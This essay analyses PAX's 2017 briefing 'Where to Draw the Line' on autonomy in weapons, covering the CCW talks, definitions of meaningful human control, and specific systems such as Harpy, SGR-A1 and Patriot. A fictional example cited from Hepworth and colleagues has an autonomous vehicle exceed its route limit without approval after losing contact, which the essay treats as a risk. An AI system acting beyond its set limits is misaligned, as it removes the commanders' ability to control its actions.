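# PAX's "Where to Draw the Line" report on growing autonomy in weapon systems

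## What the report is and why it appeared in November 2017

*Where to draw the line*, by Frank Slijper (2017), is a briefing paper from the Dutch peace organisation PAX on autonomy in weapons. Slijper describes 25 machines, most of them weapons in service or under development, and explains what each can do on its own. He sees a "slippery slope" on which humans gradually play a smaller part in decisions to use force, and he asks states to "draw a clear line".

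"Where to Draw the Line" argues that people must keep meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions, which are identifying and selecting a target and applying force to it. This control must be more than nominal, though governments and campaigners dispute what it takes in practice. PAX defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), popularly called a killer robot, as a weapon that can operate without such control once someone has activated it. PAX wants states to ban these weapons pre-emptively.

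### PAX and Frank Slijper

PAX, formerly IKV Pax Christi, is a Utrecht-based organisation that works to build peace and protect civilians in war. On its programme page *Killer Robots*, PAX says it first wrote about autonomous weapons in 2011, the year it published a report on drones that also covered fully autonomous weapons. In April 2013, PAX and other non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London to seek a ban on developing, producing or using weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control.

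PAX made its case in *Deadly Decisions* (2014), a booklet by Merel Ekelhof and Miriam Struyk that raises eight objections to autonomous weapons. Some concern consequences. A government that risks no soldiers may go to war more readily, for example, and the technology may spread. Ekelhof and Struyk place an ethical objection above these, and they take its strongest version from Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Heyns wrote that if it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence can justify their use.

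Slijper holds the same view and cites the booklet, but he gives the ethics only a few lines. In 2017 he added a catalogue of machines. Ekelhof and Struyk name five existing machines in their introduction. Slijper's catalogue includes three of them (the British drone Taranis, the American X-47B and the South Korean sentry gun SGR-A1) and 22 others.

Frank Slijper researched the arms trade before he wrote about autonomous weapons. openDemocracy's author page *Frank Slijper* lists him as a senior researcher at the Campagne tegen Wapenhandel, the Dutch campaign against the arms trade, and a research associate of the Transnational Institute. The two organisations published his *Guns, Debt and Corruption* (2013), which argued that high military spending had played a key part in the European debt crisis. He now leads PAX's arms trade programme and, according to OneWorld's Dutch author note *Frank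 Slijper*, has researched weapons and their control for 25 years.

That background probably explains the layout of the 2017 paper. Under each weapon, Slijper lists its maker and, where he could find out, its buyers. These facts matter little to the ethical argument, but a good deal to someone deciding which governments to lobby. In *Slippery Slope* (2019), he asked arms companies what limits they set on autonomy in weapons.

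### The document

The paper has 22 numbered pages. Three hold the introduction, with nearly all of the argument, ten hold the machines and four hold the 89 notes. Slijper sorts the machines into eight categories:

- loitering munitions, which are flying weapons that can circle an area for some time before diving on a target
- combat aircraft that fly without a pilot on board
- guided missiles, among them two defence systems that shoot down incoming missiles
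- robotic ground vehicles, most of which can carry machine guns
- vessels that sail without a crew
- gun posts and sentry robots for guarding borders
- security robots for places such as airports and prisons
- machines that kill animals, namely a Chinese laser that kills mosquitoes and an Australian robot that injects starfish with bile salts

An entry typically consists of a short description, a passage on the machine's automation, the maker, the buyers and a link to a video.

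Slijper worked from open sources. About a third of the notes cite manufacturers' brochures, data sheets and web pages, and much of the rest cite the defence trade press and newspapers. In the introduction he warns that manufacturers call products "autonomous" when "automated" would be more accurate, or the reverse, and that they advertise systems that may never be used. He also acknowledges that Western weapons dominate his list because open information on Chinese and Russian ones is scarcer.

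PAX commissioned Armament Research Services, a technical consultancy on weapons, to review the paper's technical basis. Slijper also cites the consultancy's database for sightings of an American loitering munition in Syria and Iraq, so it was not wholly an outsider. Still, PAX campaigns for a ban, and the review let people with no stake in the ban check its descriptions. In April 2018 PAX issued a version that corrected a few typographical errors but did not update the 2017 facts about each machine.

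Mid-November 2017 is a safer publication date for *Where to draw the line* (2017) than the 29 November given on PAX's website. Daan Kayser of PAX presented the paper in Geneva on 13 November, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2018), the Campaign's account of the November meetings. A newsletter for the delegates, *CCW Report* (2017), announced the release the same day. PAX released the companion report, *Keeping Control* (2017), at the same time, so mid-November is also the safer date for that report, which the website dates to 29 October.

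### The treaty talks in Geneva

PAX timed the two reports for a meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States adopted this treaty in October 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The UN's disarmament office explains in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* that the treaty itself is a framework of general provisions. Five separate protocols now contain the prohibitions, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war.

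The CCW appealed to campaigners for two reasons. Any member state may propose a new protocol on a weapon that the existing ones do not cover, and states had already acted early by banning blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them in war. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a few determined states can hold up all the others.

In November 2013 the members agreed to begin discussing autonomous weapons. Informal meetings of experts followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016, with a mandate to discuss the subject but not to negotiate a treaty. By Slijper's count, 78 states had spoken on the subject by the end of 2016, and 19 had called for a ban.

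The members review the treaty every five years, and at the review conference of December 2016 they made the talks formal by creating a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group is open to every member of the treaty, other states, international organisations and non-governmental groups, rather than being a small panel of specialists as its name suggests, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. It was to meet for ten days in 2017 under an Indian ambassador, Amandeep Singh Gill, and report to the members' annual meeting.

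States had agreed to hold formal talks without agreeing on their purpose. Russia had openly opposed the group, though it did not block the consensus. France, Britain and the United States supported it but wanted it to concentrate on sharing good practice and on more openness about states' legal reviews of new weapons. China had said in December 2016 that new international law was necessary. *Diplomatic Efforts Falter*, a statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, records these positions. The campaign is an interested party, but its statement includes the views of its opponents as well as its allies.

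The CCW, which pays for its meetings from dues assessed on its members, then ran out of money. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) on that year's annual meeting, the review conference had planned a first session for April 2017 if the finances were in order by 1 March, with a week in August as the fallback. The April session did not take place. On 30 May Matthew Rowland, the British ambassador who was to preside over the annual meeting, cancelled the August session as well for lack of funds.

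Several states were in arrears, but Brazil owed 86 per cent of the unpaid contributions to four disarmament treaties, including the CCW, and had last paid its CCW dues in 2010. The Campaign appealed to Brazil to settle its debt. Wareham reports that Brazil did so later in the year, which allowed the November session to go ahead. On the first day of that session, Brazil joined the states calling for a ban.

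The meeting of 13 to 17 November 2017 was the first round of formal talks on autonomous weapons and the first substantive CCW session on the subject since April 2016. Governments had half the meeting time PAX had expected, and PAX wanted them to use it to discuss which kinds of autonomy are acceptable. In the companion report, *Keeping Control*, PAX surveyed European governments' positions and found that they agreed on the need for some human control but differed on what it meant. It urged states to decide as soon as possible "on where to draw the line" between acceptable and unacceptable autonomy. Slijper's report, which uses that phrase as its title, describes the weapon systems to which any such limit would have to apply.

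### The law of war and the place of the human

Much of the talk in Geneva turned on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. It governs how the parties fight and how they treat people in their power, and leaves to other law the question whether they were entitled to go to war. Three principles govern attacks, which the International Committee of the Red Cross explains in ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026):

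- **Distinction:** parties may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** an attack on a lawful target is still forbidden if the civilian harm to be expected would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions:** those who plan and carry out an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm down, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other rules.

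These duties bind people. The ICRC accepts that a commander may use software to estimate a blast radius or likely collateral damage, but holds that the result is only information and that the commander cannot delegate the legal assessment of an attack to a machine. Slijper asks whether a weapon without meaningful human control could tell soldiers from civilians and judge whether an attack is proportionate.

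The duty to call off an attack is especially relevant to autonomous weapons because a weapon that searches for its own target for hours may meet circumstances its operator never foresaw. The operator can stop it only if they still have a link to it. An operator cannot recall an artillery shell either, but it lands soon after firing, which leaves little time for circumstances to change.

Humanitarian law applies in armed conflict, so it does not cover everything in the paper. A robot that patrols an airport or a prison ordinarily comes under domestic law and human rights law. Slijper acknowledges this difference by listing warrants, probable cause and the right to privacy among the added concerns with police machines.

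Writers on autonomous weapons usually describe the operator's role in terms of a "loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, it selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human *out* of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without any human input. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) set out these terms in 2012 in *Losing Humanity*, a report that strongly influenced the early debate.

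Supervised weapons are hard to classify because an operator with an override button may have only a few seconds and a crowded screen, and so no real chance to use it well. Human Rights Watch therefore counts a supervised weapon as "fully autonomous" when the supervision is so limited that the human is in effect out of the loop. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive applies the term "autonomous weapon system" to every supervised weapon of this kind, however attentive the supervisor, as Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) points out. Two governments could thus agree to restrict "autonomous weapons" but mean different sets of weapons.

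Slijper speaks only of the "man-in-the-loop" and has no separate term for a supervisor who can intervene. This omission matters because of the report's two stated aims. The first is to show a trend towards greater automation and autonomy by identifying systems with automated critical functions that can select and attack targets. Slijper treats autonomy in those functions as a spectrum, with varying degrees of human control. His second aim is to use examples from along that spectrum to illustrate that autonomous features are emerging rapidly and becoming a notable part of future weapons.

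The list illustrates a spectrum of autonomy better than it shows a trend. A spectrum needs only examples from several points along it, and 25 machines can supply those. Establishing a trend requires comparing weapons over time, and Slijper does little of that. Most entries describe a machine as it stood in 2017, and his main historical case, the American Patriot air defence system, had autonomous features when it entered service in 1984. He calls the rapid emergence of such features a "generally accepted notion" and offers the machines as illustrations of it. PAX also draws no conclusion about the level of human control in the listed systems, so readers must place each one on the spectrum themselves.

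## Where the report would set the limit, and whether its argument holds

The limit in *Where to draw the line* depends on how the report defines its terms. Slijper writes that autonomy "implies independence of a system", while automation still leaves "a significant man-in-the-loop who retains meaningful control of critical functions". PAX's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system specifies "sensors and/or artificial intelligence", and its deciding condition is that the weapon is "able to operate without meaningful human control".

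The report's limit depends almost entirely on meaningful control, and Slijper never explains what that consists of. The mention of sensors narrows the class of weapons very little, since even a landmine's pressure fuse is a sensor.

The words "able to operate without" are also ambiguous, because they could describe either what a weapon can do or how people use it. On the first reading, a sentry gun that soldiers can switch between supervised and unsupervised modes would always be a LAWS, and a ban would forbid anyone to make or own it. On the second, the gun would be a LAWS only in unsupervised mode, so a ban would forbid commanders to use that mode but allow armed forces to keep the gun.

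PAX's pre-emptive ban would have to identify weapons by what they can do, because nobody has used them yet, but its demand for guaranteed human control over decisions to use force is a rule about use. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would define these weapons by their design. They argue that an armed autonomous drone is still an autonomous weapon when it flies a reconnaissance mission, especially as its operators may switch it to strike mode in flight.

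GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from December of that year, characterises LAWS by what they can do and separately restricts how armed forces may use them. A state can therefore admit to owning a LAWS without admitting wrongdoing, which it could not do under PAX's definition because that definition includes the lack of meaningful control.

### The argument in steps

Slijper's case for a limit has four steps:

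1. Autonomy in weapons develops along a continuum, from simple automation to full autonomy, and in different functions of a weapon.
2. The human role in decisions to attack is shrinking. Some states are reluctant to remove people altogether, but this is unlikely to stop manufacturers, or the support they get from other states.
3. A machine should never make life-or-death decisions, because that goes against human dignity and "outsources morality in an unacceptable way".
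4. States must therefore draw a clear line that guarantees meaningful human control over the use of force, and ban LAWS pre-emptively.

Slijper raises the legal and security worries only as questions, which he does not answer. He asks whether these weapons would comply with humanitarian law, whether they would make governments readier to use force, and what would happen if dictators or terrorists got hold of them. He also asks who is responsible when something goes wrong, and what happens to human rights if the police use the same technology. He calls the ethical objection the overarching one.

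The moral claim in the third step would justify a ban by itself, if it is sound. The claims about technology make the ban urgent. To derive a rule about *control* from these claims, Slijper also has to assume that a person with meaningful control of a weapon is the one who decides to kill. He does not argue for this assumption, and much of the later dispute is about it.

Slijper's claim about manufacturers has some support in his own catalogue. He cites a 2016 report in *The Times* that BAE Systems, which built the Taranis drone, was working on the basis that customers might one day require an autonomous strike capability. PAX records in *Keeping Control* that the British government told Parliament that no planned offensive system would be able to attack targets without involving a human. But a company that anticipates demand still needs a customer, so governments' reluctance may matter more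 than he allows.

This claim is also in some tension with his remedy. If reluctant states cannot restrain the others, a treaty that binds only its members may not restrain them either. Slijper does not give what is probably the best answer, which is that a treaty shrinks the market for the weapon and makes restraint an obligation rather than a policy that the next government can drop.

### A line on a continuous scale

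Slijper's reason for his line is the moral claim about life-or-death decisions. That reason is just as strong if autonomy increases by degrees, even though any line may then look arbitrary. Italy told the CCW that human control is "a variable moving along a continuous scale", which makes clear-cut categories difficult, but that states could still group weapons by their degree of autonomy. This seems right. Speed is continuous too, and lawmakers can explain why the limit in a town should be 50 kilometres an hour and not 150, even though they could have chosen a slightly different figure.

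The continuum of autonomy does not strengthen the slippery slope argument either. Intermediate steps do not by themselves lead armed forces to adopt more autonomy; something else has to drive them, such as competition with each other for speed.

A greater difficulty is that weapons differ on several scales at once. Lundgren and Wood break an attack into six phases (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess) and point out that a weapon may be autonomous in only some of them. They consider it much less troubling for a machine to track a target that a person has found than for a machine to find the target and leave the tracking to a person. Slijper solves part of this problem by concentrating on the critical functions, which lets him ignore a drone that only lands itself.

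Control also depends on where a weapon operates and for how long. The Holy See, the only European state in PAX's survey to call for a ban, listed three factors: how closely and for how long people supervise the machine, how predictable it is, and what its surroundings contain. Norway argued that people keep meaningful control of some highly automatic weapons because their use is tightly limited in space and time. On this view, a fully automatic gun that covers a patch of empty sea for two minutes may be under better control than a less autonomous weapon that roams over a town for hours. A limit based on control will therefore not match any single level of autonomy on Slijper's continuum.

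### Dignity and the target

PAX's moral premise has wide support when stated generally. Michael Biontino, the German ambassador who chaired the 2016 expert meeting, reported a common understanding among delegations that it would be unacceptable to let a machine decide whether a person lives or dies. Germany called human control over that decision a "red line".

Governments can easily agree at this level because they can still disagree about when a machine has decided anything. Lundgren and Wood hold that machines never make decisions in a morally relevant sense and only "execute processes". If so, the wrong must lie with the people who start a process that will kill someone they have not considered. This may state PAX's objection better than PAX does, but gunners who shell a trench in an ordinary war do not consider each soldier in it either. A defender of the premise can reply that the gunners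 chose that trench at that moment, based on what they knew about it.

The premise that machines should never make life-or-death decisions fits some targets much better than others. An interceptor that destroys an incoming missile endangers no one unless debris falls on people. A munition that homes in on a radar is a harder case, because it targets an object but may kill the radar's crew. Lundgren and Wood think that aiming at objects simplifies the moral and legal questions even when people are inside them. But an attack on a tank can still kill its crew, and it is hard to see why the premise should not cover those deaths.

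PAX's definition covers every kind of target, so the ban it supports is wider than the dignity premise can justify. To justify banning weapons that attack only unoccupied objects, Slijper would need the legal and security arguments that he raises only as questions.

The ICRC proposes a line that matches the premise more closely. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. This would still permit an autonomous attack on a tank with people in it. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes, and the ICRC sees much less risk of that kind with a warship. It argues against autonomous weapons that target people more on legal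 grounds than on dignity. It finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which they would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at significant risk of unlawful attack.

Slijper's survey of 25 machines has no bearing on the moral premise. If it is always wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, it is wrong however many such machines companies sell. The survey does show that the problem concerns products already being marketed and bought, which is useful against governments that place it in the distant future. It could also help answer the factual questions. For example, Slijper reports that one South Korean gun turret cannot tell friend from foe, which bears directly on the duty of distinction. But he presents this evidence alongside the moral objection, the only one that does not need it, and does not use it to develop the others.

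### Could machines obey the law better than people?

The Czech Republic made the most direct case against an outright ban. Its representative said that most new military technologies have increased precision and reduced collateral damage, and that many military experts expect artificial intelligence to let robots follow rules of engagement better than humans can. States might therefore do better to regulate or prohibit certain autonomous features. If this forecast is correct, more civilians would die under a ban, and anyone who defends the ban on grounds of dignity has to accept those deaths.

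The forecast goes well beyond its evidence. A guided bomb is more precise because it lands closer to the point somebody chose, but choosing that point is a different task. Germany reported serious doubts among experts that a computer would ever be able to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Norway asked whether a machine could tell that a soldier was trying to surrender. Finland, France and Britain said that nobody could yet judge what future systems would be capable of, which counts equally against the Czech argument and the claim that machines can never comply. By putting ethics first, PAX avoids having to predict what the technology will be able to do.

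The Czech Republic's position was also closer to PAX's than its argument suggests. It held that the ultimate decision to end someone's life must remain under meaningful human control, and that humanitarian law already implies this. Any gain in compliance would then have to come from machines that leave that decision under human control.

### Where Britain, France and the Netherlands drew the line

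The general agreement on human control that PAX found among European governments concealed very different limits, which followed from their definitions.

Britain used the strictest definition of autonomy. Its 2011 doctrine described autonomous systems as "in effect, self-aware", and its 2017 doctrine required a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No weapon met this standard, so Britain could say that LAWS "do not, and may never, exist" and that the talks should leave out existing highly automated weapons. Lundgren and Wood suspect a political purpose, since the definition let Britain disavow autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon it had. Britain replaced it with a less strict definition in 2022.

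France defined LAWS by a "total absence of human supervision", with no communication or control link to the chain of command. It excluded remotely operated weapons, supervised weapons and existing automatic ones. Few commanders would want a weapon that nobody could communicate with or control, so a ban on these terms would forbid something armed forces have little reason to build. Read literally, the French definition would also exempt any weapon with a working radio link, even if nobody used it.

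The Netherlands, unlike Britain, accepted that autonomous weapons already exist, and gave the Harpy, an Israeli munition that attacks radars, as an example. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets with predefined characteristics after a human has decided to deploy it, and that no human can stop once the attack has begun. The operator knows the type of target but not which one the weapon will hit. In the Dutch view, people still exercise meaningful control "in the wider loop" because they program the target characteristics and decide whether to launch the weapon, and the commander who deploys it and the soldier who activates it are responsible for its use. The Netherlands rejected only weapons that would set their own rules of conduct, and considered even a moratorium on developing those unworkable because most of the technology comes from civilian research.

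PAX found three groups of weapons in these positions: static defensive systems in fairly structured surroundings, weapons that pick individual targets by preprogrammed criteria, and future machines that learn and escape human control. The dispute is over the second group, since hardly any government defended the learning machines and PAX did not make the static defences its main concern. The disputed question is whether a person who sets the criteria and launches the weapon has done enough.

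Five months after Slijper's paper, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots gave its answer in *Retaining human control of weapons systems* (2018), a briefing note for the next round of talks. The campaign argued that control only at the design stage and on initial deployment is not enough, because humanitarian law puts duties on commanders for each attack. It said that meaningful control requires predictable technology, a user with the relevant information, and the possibility of timely human judgement and intervention.

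The same note concedes, as Slijper's paper does not, that the term LAWS does not necessarily apply to every weapon with autonomy in some critical functions. A commander might identify a group of objects as the target and let sensors and algorithms direct force to individual objects within it. If the commander keeps meaningful control over the attack as a whole, the weapon falls outside the ban.

This brings the campaign closer to the Dutch position than its rhetoric suggests. Both accept that a machine may pick the individual object. They differ on how long a single "attack" may last, and how much ground it may cover, before the commander's original judgement is out of date. The campaign's test permits much of what the Dutch line permits if an attack can last nine hours and range over a whole region, but it excludes most weapons that search for targets if an attack means one engagement at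 a known place. The campaign asked states to say how they decide where and for how long a weapon may operate, but gave no figures itself.

### Making meaningful human control precise

Some governments objected to the term "meaningful human control". France called "meaningful" a vague concept. Britain found the phrase "too subjective and ambiguous" in 2016, but a year later described it as a key concept that needed a definition. The British organisation Article 36 had introduced the term in 2013, according to *Human-controllable AI* (2025). *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) explains that it rests on two ideas. A machine should not apply force without any human control, and someone who presses a button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not exercise enough control. These ideas rule out the extremes, but governments still disagree about everything between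 direct oversight and control through programming.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) has since made the components clearer by taking from earlier studies four elements that existing definitions share. Operators need training and clear, reliable information. They also need a means of intervening and enough time to use it. Developers must test the weapon until it behaves predictably and reliably, and a system of accountability must cover its whole life. Apart from accountability, these closely match the campaign's 2018 conditions. An inspector would know from them what to look for, but not how much of each is enough.

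*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) tries to quantify human control with a weighted score for how well a state understands a system (0.25), can predict its actions (0.25), can override it in real time (0.30), has time to intervene (0.10) and can audit its decisions afterwards (0.10). The weights are illustrative, and the paper acknowledges that no published study supports a particular set. Adding the components together is a more serious problem, because a weapon that allowed no time to intervene could still score 90 per cent in a simple weighted sum. The campaign treats each of its conditions as necessary, so in its view a high score for prediction cannot make up for an operator having no chance to act.

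Hepworth and colleagues would replace the term "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command", in which the commander states a mission's purpose and limits and the machine works out how to carry it out, as a subordinate officer would. They see little sense in buying autonomous machines for their speed and then making them wait for a person, and they note that an enemy can jam the communications link that close control depends on.

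Their own fictional example shows the risk. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an autonomous vehicle and tells it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 per cent detour, the vehicle's message fails to get through, and it takes the detour without approval. The commander approves it afterwards. This is sensible behaviour for an ambulance, but a weapon that exceeds its limits when it loses contact is close to what PAX wants to prohibit.

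The two sides also disagree about responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues maintain that a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment, so someone is always responsible. Stop Killer Robots replied in effect, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), that responsibility is meaningful only where control is meaningful too. If a weapon hits a bus, a commander who launched it without understanding how it would behave may be formally responsible, but it is harder to say what that commander did wrong.

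Diplomats have preferred a list of measures to a threshold. The December 2025 GGE on LAWS draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It says states *should* limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. A lawyer or an engineer can check these measures, which are more specific than anything in Slijper's paper.

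The draft is weaker in other respects. It calls for people to be able to deactivate a weapon in good time "and/or" for the weapon to have a mechanism such as self-destruction, so a timer could replace a person who can intervene. An earlier version, from November 2024, would have prohibited the use of LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human judgement and control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The later text describes such control as "needed" to ensure compliance with the law but omits the separate prohibition.

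The wording is now disputed too. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the delegates on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty asked them to put "human" before "control" as well as before "judgement".

The phrase has gained wide acceptance partly because states can read it in different ways. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) finds growing agreement that people may exercise the necessary judgement before they deploy a weapon. That position leaves room for LAWS and is close to what the Netherlands argued in PAX's survey. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Another United Nations transcript records Turkey's statement afterwards that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and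 do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

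## The weapons in the report as tests of the limit

In each of Slijper's entries, only the passage on automation bears directly on PAX's limit. Its content depends on his sources, and ranges from a claim about one machine landing on a ship to a claim about another firing at people. To separate these kinds of claim, the table identifies the machines that, by his description, can attack without a person's approval.

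| Category | Machines | Can attack without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munitions (5) | Harpy, Harop, Switchblade, Warmate, XQ-06 Fi | Harpy; Switchblade unclear |
| Unmanned combat aircraft (4) | MQ-8C Fire Scout, nEUROn, Taranis, X-47B | nEUROn |
| Guided munitions and missile defence (3) | LRASM, Patriot, SeaRAM | Patriot, SeaRAM; LRASM disputed |
| Ground vehicles (3) | Gladiator, RoBattle, THeMIS Adder | None |
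| Marine vehicles (3) | AN-2 Anaconda, Sea Hunter, Seagull | None |
| Border guns (3) | Sentry-Tech, SGR-A1, Super aEgis II | SGR-A1, Super aEgis II |
| Policing robots (2) | AnBot, a prison guard | None |
| Animal-killing robots (2) | Mosquito laser, COTSbot | Mosquito laser; COTSbot planned |

Only six of the weapons in the catalogue clearly qualify as killer robots, and one of them, the French-led nEUROn drone, was an experimental aircraft.

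The report includes the machines that kill animals because Slijper thinks they show how easily such technology spreads and how hard it may become to separate civilian from military uses. The mosquito laser's maker showed it at a Polish arms fair in 2016. COTSbot, the Australian robot, searches the Great Barrier Reef for a destructive starfish and carries enough poison for more than 200 injections. When it is unsure whether it has found one, it takes a photograph for a person to check later. Slijper mentions no similar rule for any of the six weapons.

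### Radar hunters

The Harpy fits PAX's definition more closely than any other weapon in the report. Soldiers launch it from a vehicle behind the front, and it can then fly for nine hours and dive on any enemy radar whose signal it picks up. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, advertises it as a "fire and forget" weapon. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published in the same month as PAX's report, also describes it as completely autonomous after launch.

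People choose the Harpy's search area and type of target beforehand, which was enough for the Dutch government. If it is not enough, PAX was demanding a *pre-emptive* ban on a weapon that China, India, Israel, South Korea and Turkey had already bought. Slijper does not say which view he takes. These governments would want to know, because they would have to give up the Harpy if the ban covered more than future weapons.

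Slijper describes the Harop, a larger successor to the Harpy, as having a "man-in-the-loop" and an "abort attack capability". These features seem to put it on the other side of the line from the Harpy, but an operator who can stop an attack without having to approve it is on the loop, not in it. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the Harop also has a fully autonomous mode, apparently reserved for attacks on air defences. In that mode it works like the Harpy, but Slijper's entry covers only its use under human supervision.

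Azerbaijan used Harops in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 to hit six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers. Its forces reportedly kept an operator in the loop. PAX's limit concerns who decides on an attack, so it might well have permitted the strike on the bus.

### Guns with more than one mode

A stationary sentry gun is easier to control than a munition that roams for hours, but its targets are people. Slijper writes that South Korea's SGR-A1 operates along the border with the North and has an unsupervised mode in which it fires at intruders without further human intervention. Boulanin and Verbruggen disagree, writing that the gun can reportedly only alert an operator, who warns the intruder over its audio equipment and decides whether to shoot. They write that the army tried it in Afghanistan and Iraq, never fielded it in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, and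 has since retired it.

The two surveys, published in the same month, disagree about whether one of the best-known weapons in the debate could fire by itself, and neither account is well supported. Slijper took the unsupervised mode from an academic book and some of his other details from the *Daily Mail*. Boulanin and Verbruggen infer from the 1953 armistice, which forbids weapons in the demilitarized zone, that the guns never stood there, but their notes cite a news story headlined "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ".

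More is known about the Super aEgis II, though mostly from its South Korean maker, DoDAAM. The company designed the turret to detect people, question them through a speech interface and shoot, all without an operator. Prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, DoDAAM then gave the gun three modes. In the first, an operator must enter a password and fire by hand; in the second, the operator supervises and can override the gun; in the third, nobody supervises. The company says all its customers use the first. They reportedly include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which use the turret to guard air bases.

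Governments' reluctance did hold the manufacturer back in this case, contrary to what Slijper expected, in that customers got a more restricted gun than the engineers had designed. But customers could still switch to the third mode without buying anything new. A ban on using that mode would require no change from any known customer, whereas the gun itself would become illegal if the ban covered having the mode.

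### Defences against fast threats, and a secret missile

Read literally, PAX's definition could also cover weapons that hardly anyone wants to ban. A Patriot crew can engage targets manually, semi-automatically or automatically. SeaRAM, which defends American warships against missiles, detects, tracks and engages threats without relying on the ship's combat system. Armed forces use such automatic modes when an attack would be over before a person could respond. Boulanin and Verbruggen found automatic air defences in at least 89 countries and traced them back to the Mark 56, an American system from the Second World War. Slijper places the Patriot of 1984 among the first weapons with autonomy, but the Mark 56 preceded it by some forty years.

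The short time between launch and impact is a better reason to accept these weapons than their defensive purpose. A Patriot missile flies for less than three and a half minutes, so circumstances are unlikely to change before it hits. The crew also supervises the system and can stop it. The type of target is a weaker reason, because SeaRAM can also engage helicopters, aircraft and fast boats, which may have people on board.

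An air defence system can also kill civilians when a human makes the decision to fire. On 3 July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Its Aegis combat system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. But the officers were under stress and already believed that a combat aircraft was descending to attack them, so they fired. Boulanin and Verbruggen conclude that human supervision can itself cause problems if the crew is badly trained or the display is too complex for an emergency. The case does not refute PAX's moral claim, because people made the decision. But it means that a rule requiring a human decision would protect civilians only if it also covered what the human knows and how well they are trained.

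The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), an American cruise missile, is hard to classify for a different reason, which is that the way it chooses its target is secret. It can travel hundreds of kilometres out of radio contact and locate ships with its own radar. The Pentagon called it "semiautonomous" and argued that humans were sufficiently involved in its targeting decisions. But when the *New York Times* asked how the missile chooses its target, the Pentagon's research agency and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, replied that this was classified.

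If the crew picks out one ship and the LRASM only has to find it again, a person has chosen the target. If the crew gives the missile an area and a type of ship, it is closer to a Harpy with a much larger warhead. Boulanin and Verbruggen count the LRASM among the few guided missiles with some autonomy in selecting targets, but they too found little detail.

"Where to Draw the Line" leaves out the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile. Its operators can assign it an area in which to look for armoured vehicles, and it reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings by their radar image. Operators can guide it with a laser, but nobody has to approve the target after launch. The missile was already in service in 2017, when Britain was telling other states that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist.

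### Machines that mainly move by themselves

Many of the remaining entries describe autonomy in movement. The American X-47B can take off from an aircraft carrier, land on one and refuel in the air. It has room for about two tonnes of weapons, but its task in 2017 was reconnaissance. THeMIS, an Estonian tracked vehicle with a remotely operated machine gun, follows a route and avoids obstacles by itself. The Sea Hunter, a 40-metre American vessel for tracking submarines, was unarmed. None of these is a LAWS under PAX's definition, no matter how long it can travel without a crew.

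These weapons support Slijper's argument only if autonomy in movement tends to lead to autonomy in attack. He has some evidence of ambitions to go from one to the other. One of his sources expected the Gladiator, an American ground robot, to be upgraded to "fully autonomous modes", although he notes that the programme appears to have ended. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, raised the possibility of arming the Sea Hunter, but added that humans would still make any decision to use offensive lethal force.

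Boulanin and Verbruggen found that 277 military systems in their data could direct their own movement in some way, but only 49 could engage a target without an operator's direct involvement. Navigating in the air or at sea, where there are few obstacles, is also easier than telling a soldier from a civilian in any setting.

### What the catalogue can prove

PAX declines to judge how much human control the listed systems allow, but Slijper describes the policing robots as very similar in technology to "the previous LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapon systems), meaning the machines in the earlier categories. Taken literally, this would count the unarmed Sea Hunter as a lethal autonomous weapon, along with Sentry-Tech, an Israeli border gun whose operator acts only after a commander has verified the target. The wording is probably a slip, but it remains in the corrected version of April 2018.

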